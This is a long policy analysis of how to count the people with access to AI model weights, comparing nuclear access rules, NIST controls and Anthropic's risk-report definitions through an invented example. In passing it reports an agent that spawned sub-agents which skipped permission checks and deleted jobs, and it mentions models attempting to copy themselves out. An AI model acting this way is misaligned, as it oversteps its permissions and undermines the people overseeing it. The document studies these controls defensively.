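The group resembles NIST's privileged users, but the wording about digital systems is broader because it includes people who have access or knowledge but no administrative power. A rule for weights that used the same wording would cover both the researcher who can read the file and the administrator who controls the logins.

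The stricter checks also make sense for people who grant access, since they could let an accomplice in. Under the NRC's rule, people who manage databases of applicants' files and psychologists who assess applicants must also pass a check. An AI developer might easily forget the equivalent staff, such as the person who maintains the software that produces its access list.

### Audits and inspections

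A plant's owner must have its whole access programme audited nominally every 24 months. The interval is 12 months for contractor services provided off site or without the owner's daily supervision. In the industry guide, "nominal" allows a quarter of the interval either way, so the 24-month audit could come 18 to 30 months after the previous one.

Auditors must be independent of the people who run the programme, but they can work for the same company. They assess whether the programme is effective, but the rule doesn't require them to certify how many people have access.

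The rule is stricter about contractors' records, requiring contracts to let the plant's owner audit a contractor without warning and take away copies of documents. A similar rule could help developers that rent computers. If a cloud provider refused to show who administered the machines holding a model's weights, the developer couldn't produce a complete list of who has access, however carefully it checked its own staff.

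NRC inspectors provide the outside check. In 2025 the NRC carried out 162 security inspections at power plants and Category I fuel plants and made 64 findings, 48 percent fewer than in 2024, when it carried out 180 inspections. Findings per inspection fell from about 0.7 to 0.4, so the lower number of inspections explains only part of the drop. The NRC attributes much of the drop to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control. But the total covers all kinds of security problems, so it doesn't measure how accurate the access lists are.

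### A database shared between plants

Nuclear plants need many extra workers when they shut down for refuelling or major repairs. Many of these workers then move to the next plant that is shutting down. US plants share information through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS) so that they don't have to start each background check from scratch.

Plant owners that join PADS commit to common vetting criteria. Under the NRC's rule, if a plant discovers something that casts doubt on a worker's trustworthiness, it must notify the reviewing officials that same day at any other plant where the worker has access. A person denied access at one plant can't enter another, even with an escort, until they pass the full set of initial checks.

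A shared database also makes it possible to count people across companies. If three plants each listed the same welder during a year, PADS could identify the welder as one person.

Even a perfect count from PADS, the plants' shared system, would leave out some people with unescorted access. Plants must grant this access to anyone the NRC certifies as suitable, but the Nuclear Energy Institute says that plants don't have to enter these people in PADS.

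#### What the 2010 audit found

In March 2010, authorities in Yemen arrested a suspected member of al Qaeda who had worked as a labourer at six US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He had unescorted access at these sites but no access to their computer systems or protected security information. NRC managers said there was no evidence that he had been radicalized before his most recent job at one of the sites. Two members of Congress asked the NRC's inspector general to examine how plants granted access.

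The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that NRC inspectors couldn't search PADS themselves and usually asked plant staff to do it for them. One inspector described having to look over an employee's shoulder to verify what the plant had provided. Without their own access, inspectors also couldn't check the data for unusual patterns before a visit. The auditors were concerned that the data plants supplied might be inaccurate or incomplete.

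Most of the inspectors interviewed thought direct access would help, and the audit recommended that the NRC obtain it. Unlike the NSA, which had lost its spreadsheet, the plants had a working database, but inspectors depended on the plants to show them what was in it.

The audit also described information that never reached the database. An industry investigation found that the labourer had made remarks about a possible holy war and had looked at unusual websites. A colleague had known about this, but it came to light only during the investigation. Previous employers also provided little information, because many feared a lawsuit and would confirm only a worker's dates of employment. The government redacted much of the public version of the report, including two of its three recommendations.

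#### Oversight since the audit

NRC managers generally agreed with the audit's findings. The current rule requires plants to make database records available for NRC review. That is weaker than the direct access the auditors wanted, since a plant could arguably comply by having an employee open the record while an inspector watched.

The FBI's terrorist-screening centre provides another check. The NRC was already reviewing its work with the centre at the time of the audit. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC cites plants' continued reporting of access information to the centre as one reason for relaxing the rules on checking identity. This screening could help find a dangerous person on a plant's access list, but not someone the list omitted.

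### How many people have unescorted access?

The power-plant rule doesn't require companies to publish how many people have unescorted access, but a drug-testing figure gives a rough idea of the size of one group. *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) reports on an NRC proposal to cut the annual random-testing rate for most plant owners' employees from 50 to 25 percent, which the NRC estimates would eliminate about 12,600 tests a year.

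The cut removes one test a year for every four people in the group, so the estimate implies about 50,000 people. That figure excludes contractors, licensed reactor operators, security staff and certain supervisors, who would stay at the 50 percent rate, so the number of people with unescorted access is probably higher. But being subject to drug testing isn't quite the same as having unescorted access, so 50,000 isn't a count of either the whole workforce or the people on the vital-area lists.

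The count would also depend on the date, because a plant in the middle of refuelling may have far more people on site than it does a month later. An industry total would need to either use the same date for every plant or count everyone who had access during the year, which could give a much larger number.

### What changes in 2026

In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for a wider range of reactor designs. The new rules include 10 CFR 73.120, a lighter access programme for new plants that meet an extra security criterion. The NRC describes this programme as matched to the risk and possible consequences for the public.

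In June the NRC also proposed changes to 73.56. The table compares the current rule, that proposal, and eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, which contains the new 73.120.

| | Current 73.56 | Proposed 73.56 | New 73.120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on the list | People approved for each vital area | Same | Everyone approved for a protected, vital or controlled access area |
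| Who reviews it | The manager who directs the work | Same | The official who decides on access |
| How often | Every 31 days | Every 31 days, or every six months with government monitoring | Yearly, but the list must be current at all times |
| New criminal-record check | Every five years, or three for the critical group | Every five years, or ten with government monitoring | Every ten years |
| How long the company keeps records | Five years after access ends | Three years after access ends | Three years after a new list replaces the old one |

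The new 73.120 is better for counting in some ways. It puts everyone with unescorted access on one list, so nobody has to combine separate lists for each vital area. It also requires the company to keep old lists, so an inspector could check a number the company reported a year earlier. Its weakness is that the list is reviewed only yearly, although the company must remove access promptly when someone no longer needs it. A rule for model weights could combine the complete list and saved copies from 73.120 with the monthly approval from 73.56.

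The proposed six-month renewal would apply to plants that join a government monitoring programme, such as an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints it holds. The NRC argues that continuous alerts reduce the need for repeated checks. That is a good argument for fewer criminal-record checks but a weaker one for renewing the vital-area list less often, because a plant won't learn from an arrest alert that an electrician has moved to another job and no longer needs to enter the control building.

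The proposal would also extend audit intervals from 24 to 36 months for plants' own programmes and from 12 to 24 months for contractors. These changes are part of a wider package that mostly concerns physical security. The NRC says the package would modernize decades-old rules while maintaining strong security. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the package would leave plants more vulnerable to attack and is meant to save reactor owners money.

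The NRC has asked whether it should revise or remove the term "vital areas" for power reactors. Plants now plan their defences around combinations of equipment and operator actions, and some of the equipment may be outside a vital area. If the NRC removed the term, the rule would need another boundary for its access lists.

These changes were apparently still pending in late October, when the NRC finalized a different rule on using government test data in licensing. Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, calls that rule the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order that also prompted the security proposal.

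### From doors to logins

A vital area has a limited number of doors. If each door has a lock that opens only for approved people, an inspector can walk around the area, find the doors and compare the lock settings with the approved list.

A computing cluster has many more entry points than a nuclear plant, most of them invisible, and different teams may keep the permission list for each one. A manager who approved an accurate list of researchers' logins would have covered only one entry point.

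A developer could close most of these entrances and make people use a single gateway, much as RAND proposed with its reviewed functions. The approved list would then control access much as it would at a physical door, though it would also have to include the people who maintain the gateway. Alternatively, the developer could combine the permission lists from every entrance and remove duplicate names. That would disrupt research less, but the combined list would omit anyone who used only an overlooked entrance. An inspector could find some of these gaps by checking the logs for people who had read the weights but weren't on the list.

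Monthly approval should work well for AI developers. Software can send each manager a list of names and remove anyone the manager doesn't approve by the deadline. A plant's vital areas rarely move, but weights can be copied to another server, and the developer would also need a new list each time that happened.

Escorts would work less well for protecting model weights. A plant escort can see a visitor walking towards a valve, but somebody watching a researcher's screen may not notice a program copying files in the background. Supervised users who could copy files this way should therefore be on the list too.

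A shared database would be the hardest part for AI developers to copy. They would have to agree on who belonged in it, as the plants did through their common guide. They also compete for the same researchers, and a record that one company had refused someone access to its weights could hurt that person's job prospects at all the others. The NRC's rule requires plants to tell people why they were denied access, let them provide more information and give them an impartial internal review. Developers would need to offer similar protections before they could reasonably share such records.

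## Definitions written for AI model weights

The February 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines "sophisticated insiders" as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request access to them for a limited time. This definition is based on access to computers, whereas the power-plant rule lists the people who may go through a door.

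### Sorting insiders by access

Anthropic wrote the definition to limit a security promise, not to count people. It protects its more capable models to a level it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), at which it aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights. That aim excludes sophisticated insiders, state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources. The promise still covers attacks by insiders who have no access to the systems and can't request any.

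Whether someone is a "sophisticated" insider depends on their access, not their skill. A careless researcher with standing access would be a sophisticated insider, while a trained spy in the sales department would be an unsophisticated one. This makes the definition easier to use for counting, because nobody has to judge how capable a person is.

The definition is also broader than a permission list because it refers to the systems rather than the file. For the invented folder, it would probably add the four engineers who edit the training program, if they can access the machines that run it. It might leave out the two login administrators, because the login system doesn't process weights.

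The words "can request" could greatly change the count. Suppose 30 engineers have standing access, another 400 can request a four-hour session, and ten of those sessions are open at noon. Forty people have access at noon, but 430 count as sophisticated insiders. If the company then replaced all standing access with short sessions, the number of people with access at any moment would probably fall a lot, but the number of sophisticated insiders would stay at 430.

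Anthropic's report isn't fully consistent on this point. Another appendix excludes from the promise "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access", as though these were separate groups. Someone who read only that passage and took "sophisticated" in its everyday sense might think the promise still covered most of the 400 people who can only request access.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

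Much of the hardware that runs Claude belongs to other companies. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its leading model both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies employ people who maintain the machines, and executives who can give those people orders.

In late 2025 a critic argued in public with Anthropic staff about where such people fit. Anthropic's policy at the time used the same definition of a sophisticated insider and listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic promised to resist. The critic said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have such teams, and that if a senior executive at one of these companies wanted the weights, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and make the access logs look normal. The critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights from a machine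 running the model, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, but mainly objected that a published commitment should mean what it appears to mean, and that most readers would take "insiders" to be Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors.

An Anthropic employee who works on the policy replied that the word naturally covers anyone with authorized access, including people at partner companies. On that reading, the promise did not cover the scenario. Security guidance often uses the word this way, with good reason, because authorized access is hard to defend against no matter who employs the person.

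The critic answered that this reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. These are one outsider's rough estimates, but if they are roughly right, the meaning of one word changes the count by a factor of at least 20. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights, and thought that more of the exempt people were inside Anthropic than outside it.

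The two turned out to be talking about different groups. The policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, which a data-centre manager may well have. The employee was thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and didn't know why the policy was worded differently.

| Reading of "sophisticated insider" | Is a data-centre manager with keys, but no authorization, exempt from the promise? | Estimated size of the group |
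|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people with access to the systems | No | 50 to 100 (critic) |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the systems | Yes | 2,000 to 3,000 (critic) |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorized access to the weights | No | No figure; mostly Anthropic's own people (employee) |

The employee's clarification helped Anthropic on the size of the group but made its promise harder to keep. If the manager with the keys isn't a sophisticated insider, Anthropic has to be protected against that manager. The employee believed it was, but admitted not knowing all the details of how the company had checked its partners. Anthropic's deputy security chief said the ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but couldn't discuss particular partners.

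Whether the manager could take the weights is a technical question. One participant described Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can reach customers' data. An outside security firm had reviewed the system and found no gaps. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of breaking it, and that Anthropic itself had published a list of protections that most data centres still lacked. The review is good evidence that an ordinary technician can't log in and copy a model, but weaker evidence that a skilled team couldn't get the weights by taking the machine apart.

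Another participant raised a problem unrelated to cloud providers. Criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee's account. If the exempt group includes a large share of the technical staff, a developer that leaves out attacks using their access can hardly be well protected against criminals.

### Where the wording went

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, no longer defines insiders by their access. The definition still appears in the February risk report.

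The policy's change log still explains why Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025. For weapons risks, Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model by tricking one into ignoring its safeguards than by stealing one. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risk. This is the closest the policy comes to a headcount, and its reference to employees fits the critic's reading better than the company's.

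Anthropic's view of insiders is much stricter for AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It recommends that developers of such AI protect against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. It presents this as advice for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself plans, at that stage, to keep central logs of all critical development work and search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. A count based on that plan would have to cover AI systems as well as people.

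The policy does give a number for access to Anthropic's fully unredacted risk reports, which the company promises to share with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Anthropic evidently sorts its staff by clearance and is willing to publish a minimum number of readers for a sensitive document, but it doesn't publish a maximum number of people who can access the weights.

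### What Anthropic's 2026 risk reports disclose

In February Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weight security. Some of them would produce records that somebody could use for a count.

| Control | What its records could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second employee must approve requests for access to weights | Who asked and who approved | People who could ask but haven't |
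| Only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights | Which devices, and so probably which users, could connect | Access that doesn't go through a normal login |
| Privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour | Who used privileged access, and when | Who could have used it |
| Central logs, with software that looks for unusual activity | People who read the weights without being on the list | Activity that nobody logs |

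The other six controls limit outgoing data, allow only approved software on employees' devices, require hardware login keys, keep weights out of unapproved storage, separate networks from each other, and reject privileged operations from unapproved locations. The limit on outgoing data works much like RAND's output quota.

The section on weight security doesn't include the number of people who have access. Anthropic also redacted part of its description of the two-person approval rule, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule has exceptions.

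The next report appeared on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the 186-page document on rud.is, reports that sophisticated insiders are still out of scope. Anthropic again listed ten controls. It redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

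rud.is also gives Anthropic's reasons for expecting weight security to get harder. One is that the company keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies. Each new provider also brings new staff, so a count that covered only Anthropic's employees would become less complete as the company grew.

The August report gives an approximate headcount of people with access to Anthropic's models, but not to their weights. For eleven months, people working for outside companies that supply human feedback could use the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to rud.is, there were roughly 50,000 of these people, and only the outside companies had vetted them. They could send questions to the models but couldn't copy the models. Still, the figure shows that Anthropic can estimate the size of a large, scattered group of outsiders after something has gone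 wrong, and that it is willing to publish the result.

rud.is describes another incident from the report, in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. A count based on the monitoring records would have missed the employee's agent and the agents it started.

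A count would also need to cover models that the public can't use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes Model 2, an internal system that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and that the company plans to keep for its own use. The weights of such a model may be the developer's most valuable, and a count limited to released products would omit them.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest of the industry

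*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Oscar Delaney and colleagues, quotes safety frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that also deal with threats from inside the company. OpenAI wants its safeguards to withstand malicious people, whether inside or outside the company, and misaligned models. Google DeepMind describes possible protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.

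Neither framework gives a headcount for weight access, nor does Anthropic's policy. When Delaney and colleagues recommended such counts in April 2026, they said parts of their guide went beyond current industry practice, particularly on insider threats. A leading developer might have published a figure that they overlooked, but publishing one clearly wasn't normal practice.

### Two efforts to extend NIST's controls

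The draft SL5 standard, named after the highest of RAND's five security levels, is an overlay (a ready-made selection) of NIST's controls. Version 0.1 dates from March 2026, and revisions have followed. The standard calls for weight enclaves, which are closed computing environments for the weights, and sorts personnel into five levels of sensitivity.

An enclave would provide a clear boundary for counting who can access the weights. A developer could list everyone who can enter it, then add those who can change the software inside or approve a transfer out. This would be easier than searching an ordinary company network for stray copies, although someone would still have to confirm that no copies existed outside the enclave.

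The five personnel levels would be less useful on their own, because a level describes how much trust a job requires, while weight access depends on what a person's accounts and keys allow. Like the number of NRC-U holders at a fuel plant, the number of people at each level wouldn't match the number with access. A developer would also need to state how many people at each level can read the weights, copy them, or let somebody else do so. Developers would have to put the same jobs at the same levels too, or a company could report fewer people at the top level by reclassifying a team.

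NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, including one for AI developers, in a project it renamed COSIS in October 2026. That overlay would be a natural place to fill in the blanks SP 800-53 leaves, though private developers could ignore it unless a law, a contract or a large customer required them to use it.

### A count for each kind of access

Delaney and colleagues come closest to asking for the number itself. They propose that developers report regularly on the risks of models they use internally, and that each report include the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access. They give three examples of access:

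- sending questions to the model through a software interface
- fine-tuning the model
- access to the weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable

Developers would also report how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters, and the rules for granting each kind of access.

With the count split this way, a developer couldn't hide a large group of people who can read the weights inside a total for everyone who uses the model, or report only those who can change it. Including retired models is also sensible, since old permissions tend to remain in place.

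The proposal leaves some choices open, such as whether to count people at every level of access they have or only at their highest. If 2,000 people at a company can query an internal model, 150 of those can also fine-tune it, and 40 of those 150 can also reach the weights, the developer could report 2,000, 150 and 40 under the first method or 1,850, 110 and 40 under the second. The figure for weights is the same either way, but a regulator comparing the other figures across companies would need to know which method each had used.

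More seriously, Delaney and colleagues don't define access to weights, so one developer could report nominal access and another effective access. "Employees and contractors" is ambiguous in the same way as "insiders". A cloud provider is a contractor in a sense, but a developer could easily leave the provider's technicians out of the count. AI agents would not appear in the headcount either, because the guide covers their permissions in a separate part of the report.

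The word "approximate" is reasonable for a company whose staff changes every week, but it limits what a regulator can see. If developers rounded to the nearest hundred, a regulator would miss a rise from 60 to 140 because both would be reported as 100. For small groups, a better rule might be to require the exact number on a fixed date.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to report at least every three months, and to provide an update within 14 days if a change has undermined their argument that their internal use is safe. If a system's risks hadn't changed, the quarterly report could repeat most of the previous one, but it should still update figures such as access counts. Developers would have to explain any omission, so the regulator would at least see that a count was missing.

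### Should the counts be public?

Delaney and colleagues recommend sending information on insider threats to regulators in a separate, confidential annex. They argue that a malicious insider could exploit a detailed account of who gets access and how the company vets and monitors them. They compare this information to the results of penetration tests (hired attempts to break into a company's systems), which companies rarely publish for the same reason.

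This is a strong argument for keeping the access rules and monitoring methods secret. It is a weaker argument for withholding the total number of people with access, which the guide also places in the annex. Learning that 40 people can read a model's weights wouldn't tell a foreign intelligence service who they are. Very small numbers are more sensitive, though. If a company revealed that three people could approve a transfer of weights, and their job titles were on a networking site, the service might be able to identify them and try to bribe or threaten them. A sudden jump in the total might also reveal a new cluster or partner.

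Delaney and colleagues advise developers to consider that a misbehaving AI system might get hold of what they publish. According to rud.is, Anthropic had a similar concern in August, when it withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public report, partly to keep them out of AI training data. Again, this risk matters more for a description of a weakness than for a headcount.

The US government has released national totals of people with security clearances but redacted the NSA's figures for privileged users. Readers can learn little about any one office from a total of four million, whereas an AI developer's figure could describe a single team. As a compromise, the developer could publish a range, such as "25 to 50", and give the exact figure and the definition to the regulator.

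A drawback of confidentiality is that if only the regulator sees the counts, no one else can notice that two companies have used different definitions. The GAO audit of clearance data showed that many errors can remain when a central office collects figures without checking them. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the value of their reports depends on whether regulators can assess them.

### Laws and commitments that could carry a count

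Developers can report how many people have access to their model weights even if the main AI laws and commitments don't mention such a count. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose texts are nearly identical, require developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Developers must also report on the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A count of people with weight access would fit in those reports, and Delaney and colleagues designed their guide partly to provide content for them.

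The two state laws resemble SP 800-53 in that, according to Delaney and colleagues, they require a company to describe its practices and follow that plan but set no minimum standard for it. A developer that promised to give fewer than 50 people access to its weights would be bound by that promise, but it could also comply without making one, which gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague.

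The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about security. Developers that sign it must protect against insider threats, including attempts by models to copy themselves out, and must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. A regulator could reasonably ask how many people still have access under those measures, but the description doesn't have to include that number, and the Code binds only its signatories. Delaney and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers models that a company uses only internally.

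Incident reports are a poor substitute for keeping a list of who can access the weights. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. After a theft, investigators would want to know who had access, and a company that had never kept a list would have to reconstruct one, as the NSA tried to do.

An outside reviewer could confirm that a count exists and that its definition makes sense without publishing the number. Under its current policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review if a risk report covers models above its threshold for automated research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Reviewers would see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They would state publicly whether the report contained enough information and whether the redactions were reasonable.

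That requirement hadn't yet taken effect in August, because Anthropic judged that its models were still below the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review at any time but had not done so for that report, according to thezvi. If Anthropic included a count among its security measures, its policy would also help keep the figure current, because the company has promised either to keep its practices in line with what a risk report describes or to track and report noteworthy changes.

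The White House accord, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, may bring in outside auditors sooner. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If those standards define weight access and require a dated list of who has it, auditors could check the list against the companies' systems. If they only require "appropriate access controls", an auditor could approve a company no matter how many people had access, as a NIST assessor can.

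## One invented developer counted under each definition

The company in this section and all its figures are invented. It has one model capable enough to fall under a rule on weight security, and it runs that model on a cloud provider's machines. Eight groups, with 575 people in total and no overlap, have some power over the weights.

| Group | People | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Administrators of the storage that holds the weights |
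| B | 8 | Custodians of the encryption keys |
| C | 40 | Administrators who can change permissions but can't log in where the weights are held |
| D | 150 | Researchers with permission to read the weights |
| E | 250 | Researchers without that permission who run their own code on machines where the weights are loaded |
| F | 30 | Managers who can direct transfers of weights or alter security procedures |
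| G | 60 | Guards |
| H | 25 | The cloud provider's engineers, who control the host machines |

Like the four engineers in the earlier folder example, any of the 250 researchers in group E could use their code to copy the weights, because nobody reviews it before it runs.

The storage system decrypts the weights automatically for its administrators, and no special hardware stops the provider's engineers from reading a running model. The 437 people in groups A, D, E and H could therefore each copy the weights without help. The other 138 would need help. A custodian has a key but not the file, a permission administrator could give an accomplice access to the file, a manager could order a transfer, and a guard could let a thief in. The company's other 2,000 employees can send the model questions but have no way to reach the weights.

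### From 60 people to 575

| Definition | Sum | Count | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, administrative functions only | A + B + C = 12 + 8 + 40 | 60 | The provider's engineers are outside the system |
| NIST, with weight reading declared privileged | A + B + C + D = 60 + 150 | 210 | The developer chooses to declare it |
| PCI-style scope | A + B + C + D + E + H = 210 + 250 + 25 | 485 | Managers and guards are out of scope |
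| Nuclear job test | All eight groups = 485 + 30 + 60 | 575 | A theft with one accomplice counts |
| Vital-area list for machines holding usable weights | A + D + E + H = 12 + 150 + 250 + 25 | 437 | Everyone listed still needs the access |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 wording, own staff only | A + D + E = 12 + 150 + 250 | 412 | Nobody else can request access |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 wording, with provider staff | A + D + E + H = 412 + 25 | 437 | Nobody else can request access |

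The highest count is almost ten times the lowest, for the same company on the same day.

#### The two NIST counts

NIST's *privileged user* entry gives nearly identical definitions from several of its publications, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and an earlier version of its Cybersecurity Framework, so a developer that switched between them would have no obvious reason to change its count. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(7) Privileged User Accounts* includes notes on privileged roles that follow NIST's and cover the jobs of groups A, B and C.

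The count of 60 includes only 12 of the 437 people who could copy the weights without help. Declaring that reading the weights is privileged raises the 12 to 162, but still leaves out the 250 researchers who run their own code.

Even the narrow count would rise, from 60 to 85, if the developer treated the host machines as part of its own system. CSF Tools' *03.01.07*, which reproduces part of SP 800-171, lists installing patches and changing system settings as privileged functions, and the cloud provider's engineers presumably do both.

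The count could change more if the 250 researchers in group E have full administrator rights on the machines that run their jobs, which makes installing software easier. Counting them would bring the total to 310. But STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces a note that lets organizations restrict local accounts, which work on one machine, differently from accounts that work across a network. A developer could cite this note to argue that local rights don't make its researchers privileged users, though the argument would be weak if the machine has the weights loaded on it.

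#### The payment-card scope

The PCI-style count adds everyone who can affect the weights through a computer account. It leaves out the managers, who give orders, and the guards, who watch doors. This is an assumption, because the PCI Security Standards Council includes people who could affect the data's security even if they never handle it. The best argument for leaving them out is that neither group has an account on the systems in scope, so a review of user accounts wouldn't list them.

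An assessor might well reject that defence for managers who can alter security procedures. Adding those managers brings the count to 515, and adding the guards brings it to 575, the same as under the nuclear job test.

#### The two nuclear counts

Under the job test in section 11.11, as reproduced by eCFR, the guards and managers match jobs that the NRC names. The storage administrators, both groups of researchers and the provider's engineers could steal the weights alone. The collusion clause covers the permission administrators, because one of them could give access to a friend in the sales department who lacks the higher authorization. The key custodians are the least certain group. They qualify if an accomplice could get an encrypted copy, such as a backup.

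The rule requires a list of jobs, which for this company could be eight lines long. Someone would have to look up who holds each job to get the count of 575 people, and vacancies would lower that count without changing the list.

The vital-area count leaves out people who can't log in to the machines. This follows the wording on access lists in eCFR's *§ 73.56 Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, but the section's wider vetting rules would also cover the 40 permission administrators and the 60 guards. A developer following this section could therefore report either 437 people on its access list or at least 537 in its vetting programme.

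#### Anthropic's wording

The counts of 412 and 437 use the definition in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. Which count applies depends on whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders, a point of dispute discussed earlier.

The policy was also inconsistent about people who can request access. Anthropic treated them as sophisticated insiders, but it defined a "basic" insider risk as coming from someone who doesn't *have* persistent or time-limited access. Under a literal reading, an employee who could request a session but hadn't done so fits both definitions, so Anthropic's promise both covered and excluded that employee.

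Letting the 30 managers request a session would raise the counts to 442 and 467, even if their daily work stayed the same.

The vital-area list and the wider reading of Anthropic's definition both count the same 437 people in this example, but the two counts could differ. If 100 of the researchers in group E moved to other work, their managers should remove them from the vital-area list, which would fall to 337. The count under the wider reading would stay at 437 if those researchers could still request a session.

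### Testing the counts with two changes

A useful count should fall when fewer people can copy the weights, and it shouldn't move when only the names of accounts change.

For the first test, the developer puts the 250 researchers in group E behind an interface. They send jobs to the model and receive results, but they can't run their own code beside the weights, and the interface releases too little data for anyone to extract the model. The storage administrators maintain the interface.

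For the second test, the company returns to its original arrangement, in which it had declared reading the weights to be privileged. It now renames the readers' 150 privileged accounts "standard research accounts" without changing any permissions.

| Count | Original | Interface for group E | Readers' accounts renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, administrative functions only | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| NIST, with weight reading declared privileged | 210 | 210 | 60 |
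| PCI-style scope | 485 | 485, or 235 if an assessor accepts the isolation | 485 |
| Nuclear job test | 575 | 325 | 575 |
| Vital-area list | 437 | 187 | 437 |
| Anthropic's wording, own staff only | 412 | 162, or 412 if group E can request access | 412 |
| Anthropic's wording, with provider staff | 437 | 187, or 437 if group E can request access | 437 |

#### Why the interface changes some counts

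Under the nuclear job test, a researcher behind the interface can't copy the weights alone or with another such researcher. Everyone who can still copy them has the higher authorization, so the collusion clause doesn't put the 250 back on the list. A team leader who could order a weight reader to make a copy would still qualify, and the figure of 325 assumes that group E has no such leaders. The figure also depends on who maintains the interface. If 15 of the researchers could change its code, the count would be 340.

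The narrow NIST count stays at 60 because the developer hasn't changed anyone's administrative functions. NIST's catalogue covers this kind of protection under a separate control on information flow, which NIST says regulates where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information". One enhancement of that control, "access only", lets people use data in a protected area but not transfer it out. A developer could greatly improve its protections under that control without changing its number of privileged users.

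NIST also provides for privileged administrators who can disable or reconfigure the filters on such a system. Anyone who can do this to the interface could reopen the route to the weights and so belongs in the count. In this company, those people are the 12 storage administrators, whom every count already includes.

The payment-card count is slower to change because the researchers still have accounts that the company must review. The cautious figure is 485 unless the assessor agrees that the researchers' computers are isolated well enough to be out of scope, in which case the count falls to 235.

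Anthropic's phrase "access to systems that process model weights" makes more sense if it means access that could expose the weights, which gives a count of 162 or 187. The phrase arguably also covers a researcher who sends jobs through an interface, but that reading would make the 2,000 employees who only ask the model questions sophisticated insiders too.

Anthropic's safeguard plans from October 2024 include changes of this kind. The company planned to give researchers good tools "without direct access to model weights" and to replace persistent, high-privilege access with temporary grants that need a justification and another employee's approval (Anthropic, 2026). The tools would reduce the number of people who could copy the weights, but the temporary grants might not.

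#### Why renaming changes only one count

Renaming the readers' accounts removes 150 people from the broader NIST count in an afternoon. It could also make the company less safe, because under the control reproduced in SPARTA's *AC-6(7)*, the organization chooses whose privileges to review. If this company reviews only privileged users, it will stop reviewing the 150 readers' privileges.

The narrow count is harder to lower this way. The developer could try calling its permission administrators "access support staff", which would take the count from 60 to 20. An assessor could object by citing NIST's examples of privileged functions, which include creating accounts. Those examples don't include loading weights, so the assessor would have less basis for challenging a similar relabeling of the researchers.

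### What an auditor would need

An auditor could start every count with an inventory of the machines and copies, an export of the permissions on each, and a staff list that links accounts to people. Each definition then requires additional information.

| Count | Further evidence | Where two auditors might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 60 or 210 | The developer's list of privileged roles and the people who hold them | Whether the system includes the provider's host machines |
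| PCI-style scope, 485 | The record of how the developer set its scope, and tests of any isolation it relies on | Who "could" affect the weights' security |
| Nuclear job test, 575 | Job descriptions, rules for reviewing code, and attempts to copy the weights from each kind of job | How much time, skill and help to allow the thief |
| Vital-area list, 437 | Dated lists, managers' approvals and login records from the machines | Who still needs access |
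| Anthropic's wording, 412 or 437 | Current access, plus the rules on who may request it | What counts as a system that processes weights |

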